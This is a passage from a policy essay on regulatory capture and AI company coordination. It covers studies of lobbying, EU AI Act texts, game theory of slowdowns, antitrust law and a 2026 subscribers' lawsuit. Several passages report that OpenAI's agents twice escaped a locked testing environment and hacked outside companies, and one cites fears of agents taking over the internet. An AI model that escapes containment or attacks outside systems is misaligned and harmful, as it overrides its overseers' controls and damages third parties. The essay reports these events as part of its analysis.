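The results depended heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Every article in the experts' collection contained at least one mechanism, while 11 of the Reuters articles contained none. Birhane and colleagues explain that they deliberately chose articles about regulation and narrative capture for that collection. The combined figures for all 100 articles therefore don't describe news coverage in general, let alone the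 behaviour of AI companies.

A bigger problem is that the coders recorded conduct that might help a company capture a regulator, but did not test the two conditions for capture, which are that the conduct changed a rule and that the public lost by it. A company that ignores copyright law may be behaving badly, but it has not captured a regulator by doing so, and a court may still punish it. A minister who says that regulation slows innovation may be repeating a lobbyist's argument or may have reached that view independently, and in some cases may be right.

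Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and cannot speak to causal effects on regulation. Yet they draw a much bolder conclusion, that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. In their public summary, they also describe all 100 articles as published around the summits and the trilogues, although they selected only the Reuters articles that way.

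The list of mechanisms is still a useful checklist for investigators. The number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, or Reuters may have reported on them differently.

### Reading three EU texts

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, looked for the industry's influence in the text of the rules. They compared the AI Act and the Code of Practice with the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. They read each document closely and coded passages under eight headings, such as the desired future, the risks and who is responsible.

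The 2019 guidelines gave roles to developers, executives, regulators and citizens, and warned against treating ethics as box-ticking. The Code of Practice is much more technical. Companies that sign it write their own safety frameworks, define which risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU now treats large technology companies as partners in making the rules and turns political questions about AI into technical ones.

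A close reading can establish who has which duties, who has discretion and which subjects a text leaves out. The point about acceptable risk is strong, because a company that sets its own limit has real power over how the rule affects it. But responsibility can also be a burden, and campaigners had demanded that the law make developers responsible for their models. The rules' focus on developers therefore does not by itself show that developers got what they wanted.

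Reading the texts also cannot show who caused the wording. Oleart and Flores Moleón find the 2019 guidelines the most open to public debate of the three. Yet Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group that wrote them, called the process "ethics-washing". A text that sounds high-minded can still suit companies well, especially if it is not binding.

Some of the readings also go too far. Oleart and Flores Moleón write that the AI Act never acknowledges the environmental impact of developing AI, but the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy use. They also remark that the Act never mentions the large technology companies directly, but this means little because laws normally assign duties to roles such as "provider" without naming companies.

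### Do warnings of catastrophe serve the largest companies?

The interviewees mostly worried that companies wanted weak rules, but in 2023 some prominent AI researchers accused the leading laboratories of wanting strict ones. On this view, companies such as OpenAI exaggerate the danger of advanced AI so that governments will adopt rules that large companies can afford and smaller or open-source developers cannot.

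On 29 October 2023, days before the British summit, Meta's Yann LeCun wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. He told fellow researchers who warned about AI that they were helping people who lobbied for a ban on open research. DailyAI quotes his fear that, without open-source AI, a few American and Chinese companies would "control people's entire digital diet". In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, LeCun attributes the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely.

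Andrew Ng had made a related complaint in the spring, when he called a government-imposed pause anti-competitive.

Hassabis denied in a CNBC interview, carried by NBC Chicago, that DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture. DeepMind was closely advising the British government on AI at the time.

Neither the denial nor the accusation is convincing without other evidence, because both men worked for companies with something to gain. Meta released its Llama models for others to download and build on, so rules against open models would have hurt it more than OpenAI. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of company figures whose complaints about capture suit their interests, and cite LeCun as one example.

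The best evidence for the accusation is that Altman asked the US Congress in May 2023 to license the most powerful AI systems, since licensing is the standard way to keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator and accepts that capture is a risk. But it says the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades, and that large technology firms have more often used existing rules to their advantage. Also, not all of the largest companies warned of catastrophe. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was not worried about human-level AI arriving soon.

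Someone who sincerely warns about AI can also profit from the warning. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that some companies genuinely support regulation, but that others with more selfish aims can co-opt their position. Even someone who knew everything Altman believed would not know from that whether licensing would have helped or harmed the public.

### Safety arguments for lighter rules

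Companies can also use safety arguments to get weaker rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety techniques can steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Its main example is evaluations, which are developers' tests for dangerous abilities in a model. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety policies, which promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they also call the science of testing "nascent". In 2024, while California's legislators were considering a safety bill called SB 1047, Amodei told them that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

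Both claims can be true. A test may be good enough for a company to act on and revise every few months, but too unsettled for a law that takes years to amend. But if both claims are accepted, the company stays in charge until the science matures, and it may have considerable influence over when that happens.

The AI Now Institute describes a similar pattern in the wider industry. The US government had accepted an approach to AI safety that relied on the industry's own expertise. Large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on only the largest AI companies, and only for a narrow class of advanced models.

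Yew and Judge also give two examples from Google's response to the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the law, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The adopted Act exempts it, except for high-risk systems, banned uses and systems with transparency duties. Google also argued for techniques that protect privacy by training a model without collecting people's data in one place. It said that using them would make it difficult to comply with the rules on datasets or give regulators direct access to the data. The Act contains no explicit exemption for these techniques.

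Google therefore got part of one request and apparently not the other. The match on open source does not prove Google's influence, because many other developers wanted the same exemption. Yew and Judge do not deny that the techniques can protect people. Training without central data collection can protect privacy and also make it harder for a regulator to check what went into a model.

### Testing the two accusations

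The two accusations predict different private requests, which are harder to dismiss as publicity than speeches about extinction.

| | If companies want weak rules | If laboratories want barriers against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on model builders | Ask for fewer | Ask for costly duties that also cover small developers |
| Open-source models | Accept an exemption, or ask for one | Oppose an exemption |
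| Licensing | Avoid it, or support it only in vague terms | Propose detailed rules that rivals would struggle to meet |

A company's position on rules that bind only the largest developers is less informative. The company might oppose them because it wants weak rules in general, or because they would not hold back its smaller rivals. The fight over SB 1047 therefore fits the first accusation without ruling out the second.

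In their papers in Europe, the companies mainly asked for fewer duties on model builders, which mostly fits the first accusation. Google's request on open source is the opposite of what LeCun's theory predicts. By October 2023 Microsoft wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, which would have spared most smaller developers.

Large companies did ask for rules that would have made smaller firms carry more of the cost of complying, but those firms were mostly their customers. The companies argued that risk depends on how AI is used, which did not require them to warn of a catastrophe.

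The European papers are weaker evidence of what the laboratories wanted elsewhere. LeCun was writing about AI policy in general, and most of the published company papers on the AI Act come from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, so they reveal little about Anthropic. A company might also oppose duties in Brussels, where a law was about to pass, while supporting licences in Washington, where it could still hope to design the system. To test that, researchers would need the licensing proposals that laboratories gave to American and British officials, and internal papers on how those proposals would affect competitors.

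## Coordination between companies on slowing AI development

In 2023 Sundar Pichai said that Google would achieve little by stopping training if others carried on. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that the whole industry should slow down, and some wanted to work out together how to do it. Doing so would be coordination, which means acting on a shared understanding rather than reaching the same position independently. Companies can coordinate what they ask of governments or what they do with their own products. Competition law gives them far more freedom to lobby together than to decide together to hold products back.

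### Why a company may wait for its rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow AI development or race. The invented numbers below represent what each outcome is worth to each company, counting both profits and the damage it would suffer from accidents.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

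Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 6 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 4 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI laboratories.

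A promise to slow down does not help here, because each company still gains by breaking it. But if a government imposed a fine of more than 3 on any company that raced, each company would do better to slow down, whatever its rival did.

In this game, a company would race even if its rival slowed down, but AI companies say they would slow down if the others did. Their position makes sense if each company thinks racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 5 instead of 8. A then prefers to slow down if B does (6 against 5) and to race if B races (4 against 1), so its choice depends on how much it trusts B to slow down. If *p* is the chance that B slows down, slowing is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing is better only if *p* is above 75%.

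The two games call for different remedies. In the second game, inspectors who could confirm that B had slowed down might be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections would not be enough, because A would gain by racing even if it knew that B had slowed down.

Neither game includes the companies' customers. The table would describe a price-fixing cartel, which competition law exists to prevent, if "slow down" were replaced with "charge a high price". Two AI companies might want to slow down together because it would make accidents less likely, or because they could spend less on competing while their customers waited longer for better models.

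### What the law counts as an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company that acts alone, even if it watches its rivals and copies them. For example, two petrol stations can match each other's prices without breaking the law, as long as they have no understanding to do so.

Courts look for evidence that companies did more than react to the same circumstances. They ask whether the companies communicated, whether they suddenly changed their behaviour together, and whether each acted in a way that would have been against its own interest unless the others did the same. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, which named all eight. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court accepted that they had conspired, without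 proof that they had talked to one another. In *Twombly* (2007), the court threw out a complaint that telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territory, because each had its own reasons not to expand.

If there was an agreement, courts must then decide how strictly to judge it. Some kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a coordinated pause would be illegal per se if a court saw it as a limit on output.

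Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that companies may not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

EU law also bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. The EU's top court held in the *Wood Pulp* case (1993) that parallel behaviour proves such a practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. The ban expressly covers limits on "technical development", but it exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restrictions are indispensable and leave real competition.

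Antitrust authorities have acted against companies for slowing technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Both cases concerned pollution controls, which protect the public, whereas AI companies say they would hold back capabilities for the public's protection. That difference would help AI companies under the European exception, but probably less in an American court.

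### What the companies had already agreed

AI companies have coordinated openly on safety since the summer of 2023.

| Date | Arrangement | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House, by seven companies | Test models before release, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content |
| 26 July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Work together on safety research and good practice, and share what they learn with governments |
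| May 2024 | Commitments at the Seoul AI summit, by 16 companies | Publish safety policies, and stop developing a model if they cannot keep its risks below limits they set |
| March 2025 | Agreement among the forum's members, which by then included Amazon and Meta | Share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities |

The Seoul commitments came closest to a joint slowdown. But each company set its own limits and would stop only if its own model crossed them, so no company's promise depended on another's. None of these arrangements set a common pace. They more closely resemble the standards and threat warnings that competitors in many industries exchange. A government invited the companies to make two of the arrangements.

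In 2023, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were legal under competition law.

### Matching positions on the AI Act

The companies' requests on the AI Act overlapped considerably. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted rules for uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and Microsoft and Google both opposed compulsory outside testing. Each request would have saved the company money whatever its rivals asked for, so one would expect this overlap even if the companies had never spoken. One would also expect them not to pause in 2023 without any coordination, since each company in the payoff table races when it decides alone.

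The companies also disagreed in ways that a close joint strategy would probably have avoided. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, which Google and Microsoft both signed.

Google and Microsoft used identical wording on discrimination, which is better evidence of coordination, perhaps through a trade association. Companies are known to coordinate through trade associations, as they did for the 2022 statement against covering general-purpose AI under EU AI regulation.

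But this coordination was about what to ask of government. American courts protect joint petitions to government, even when the petitioners hope to harm their competitors. The matching papers are therefore not evidence of an illegal agreement, and they contain nothing about how fast any company would develop its models.

### The July letter and Amodei's essay

Two incidents in 2026 prompted active discussion of slowing AI development. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way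 to pause.

Employees of several laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not call for one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

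The letter was not purely an employees' initiative. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and that he wanted the government, not any one company, to control the tools and the decisions. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's own statement that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

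On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

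- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

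In terms of the payoff tables, the evaluators provide verification. That would be enough if companies want to slow down once their rivals have, but not if each is waiting for a chance to get ahead.

Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. The organisers of the pause letter might reply that they mainly wanted time to write rules and set up audits, work that did not depend on how capable the models were. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

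Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who by then ran SpaceXAI, publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

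Amodei thought the second step might break competition law. He wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

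The response in Washington was unenthusiastic. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" and said they needed nobody's permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and said making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

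Sacks was right about a company that slows down alone. But if several companies agree to slow down, an adviser's encouragement would not bind a court or stop their customers from suing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, alleges that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Stan reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

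The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not on internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also cites the July letter, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

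The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They give up little by conceding this, since the law protects joint petitions anyway.

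The sequence of statements resembles *Interstate Circuit*, in which a letter was enough to suggest a common plan because every recipient knew the others had received it. Under the self-interest test, slowing down is also better evidence of coordination than lobbying is, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers. Lehane's remark shows that at least three of the companies had been in contact.

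A company can call for an industry slowdown without agreeing to one. The only specific promise that Altman matched was to give outsiders access, which does not delay any product. Amodei wrote that coordination on pace still needed government support, which suggests that he did not think he had already arranged it. Lehane's several weeks of joint work may have been about a slowdown, or about security tests of the kind the Frontier Model Forum was set up to share. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that this harmed subscribers.

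The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The request does show that he saw a legal risk. But a typical cartel doesn't ask for permission in public, and if courts treated such requests as incriminating, companies would have a reason to stop making them.

The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. When Levine (2026) updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* on 3 October, the case was still at the complaint stage and the court had not certified a class. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages, which would be much better evidence of what the companies agreed than speeches are.

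### An exemption or just guidance?

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a narrower proposal already before Congress, a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to let AI laboratories share information about threats without breaking competition law. The bill would not obviously cover the talks that Amodei had in mind, because warning a rival about an attack is very different from agreeing how fast to develop AI.

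The legal risk also depends on how a scheme works. Lawfare discusses a proposal by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger. The more firmly the scheme commits developers to pause, the more it looks like an agreement to limit output. But a pause triggered by a failed test is easier to defend than a general promise to go slower, because it ends once the danger has been reduced.

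Lawfare also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two US competition authorities, could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would not need a new law, but it would not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which a group of competition experts answered a question about such cooperation. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. Some favoured "business review letters", in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the 1978 case about engineers, thought the authorities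 should not weigh safety against competition at all. At least one was open to an exemption.

These opinions are informed, but they don't measure what the profession thinks, because the Chamber chose the experts, quotes them anonymously and gives no totals. They do suggest that Amodei's waiver would face resistance even from people who accept some cooperation as reasonable.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

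### The November proposals

In late November, Amodei (2026) published an outline for US legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself. The gap between 14 days and 60 or more roughly matches the payoff table's prediction for a company that will accept some burden alone,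 but much more if its rivals have to bear it too.

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. In October he had complained more specifically about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classed models as "frontier" if their training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold as in the AI Act. Sacks said that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In 2023 perhaps only GPT-4 and one or two other models exceeded that threshold. Computing power has become cheaper since then, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more companies that are far behind the leading developers.

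On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. The timing could mean that the companies planned this together or that each knew when the others would speak.

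Any such limit needs a yardstick. One simple candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, or parts of words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models score lower.

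A limit based on perplexity could push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

Google had objected to computing thresholds on similar grounds in 2023. Such arguments can be correct and also serve a company's interests, because each company will prefer a measure on which its own next model has room to improve. A capability ceiling agreed between companies would also carry more risk under competition law than any other part of these plans, because it would directly limit how good the companies' products could be. A government-imposed limit would avoid most of that risk.

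### Safety or self-protection?

A selfish motive is plausible for nearly everyone who backed a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to go slower, and a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that is behind can also gain, because a slower leader is easier to catch. Since the motive applies equally well to the leader and its pursuers, it does little to explain why any of them spoke up.

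Some of the record fits the protective explanation poorly. Anthropic first asked about the legal limits of coordination in 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's November plan would let American states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted a comfortable federal law would probably ask for the opposite on both points. But large companies can afford lawsuits and 50 sets of rules more easily than small ones, so this is not conclusive.

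Sacks's complaint about the threshold is the best evidence on the other side, because one would expect a laboratory seeking barriers against rivals to favor rules that burden small developers. The company papers on the AI Act had shown little sign of this. But Sacks opposes the bill, and the 10²⁵ figure may simply have been borrowed from existing law. His complaint would be much weaker if Anthropic agreed to raise the threshold as the technology advances.

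Conduct is a better guide than motive, especially where it costs a company something.

| What to look for | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slowing down alone, without a promise from rivals | Anthropic's 14-day wait; OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped |
| Letting outsiders check and report | Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators; OpenAI had promised to match it |
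| Sparing developers far from the front | In dispute, over the 10²⁵ threshold |
| Accepting a limit that would stop the company's own next model | Not yet tested |

OpenAI's pause is notable because the company had no guarantee that others would follow. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents again got out of a secure environment. But a company whose systems have just attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, whatever it thinks about the pace of the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic had told critics that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. That may be true of a long pause, but it is less convincing about a delay of a few weeks, which Anthropic has since shown it can manage.

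The last row of the table would be the most informative. Companies can support a limit at almost no cost before it exists, but a leading company that supports a limit and then withholds a finished model because of it gives up revenue.

### What the companies asked of Europe

The 2026 proposals were aimed mainly at the US government and other laboratories. The July letter was addressed to the US government, Amodei proposed legislation for Congress, and OpenAI proposed capability limits for the laboratories to agree on. Mills reports that in September OpenAI also called for international technical standards led by the United States. The coordination among democracies in Amodei's first essay could include the EU, but he did not propose amending the AI Act. In their published papers on the Act, the companies did not ask for limits on the speed of development or on capability either.

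AI companies do most of their research in the United States, so the EU would find it hard to enforce a rule about how soon a laboratory may use a new model internally. The EU does have leverage over any model that a company wants to sell there.

EU competition law would apply to a joint slowdown agreed elsewhere if it affected European customers, even with an American waiver. Constantin writes that in Europe the companies have "nobody to ask", which is nearly right. The EU stopped approving individual agreements in advance in 2004 and now expects companies to judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exception, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

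Some of the companies sounded quite different about outside testing in Europe. In 2025, Google and Microsoft tried to make independent assessment optional under the Code of Practice. A year later, Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, welcomed an essay whose first proposal was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Models had become much more capable in between, so this may be an honest change of mind. Google could show this by asking the AI Office to add embedded evaluators to the Code.
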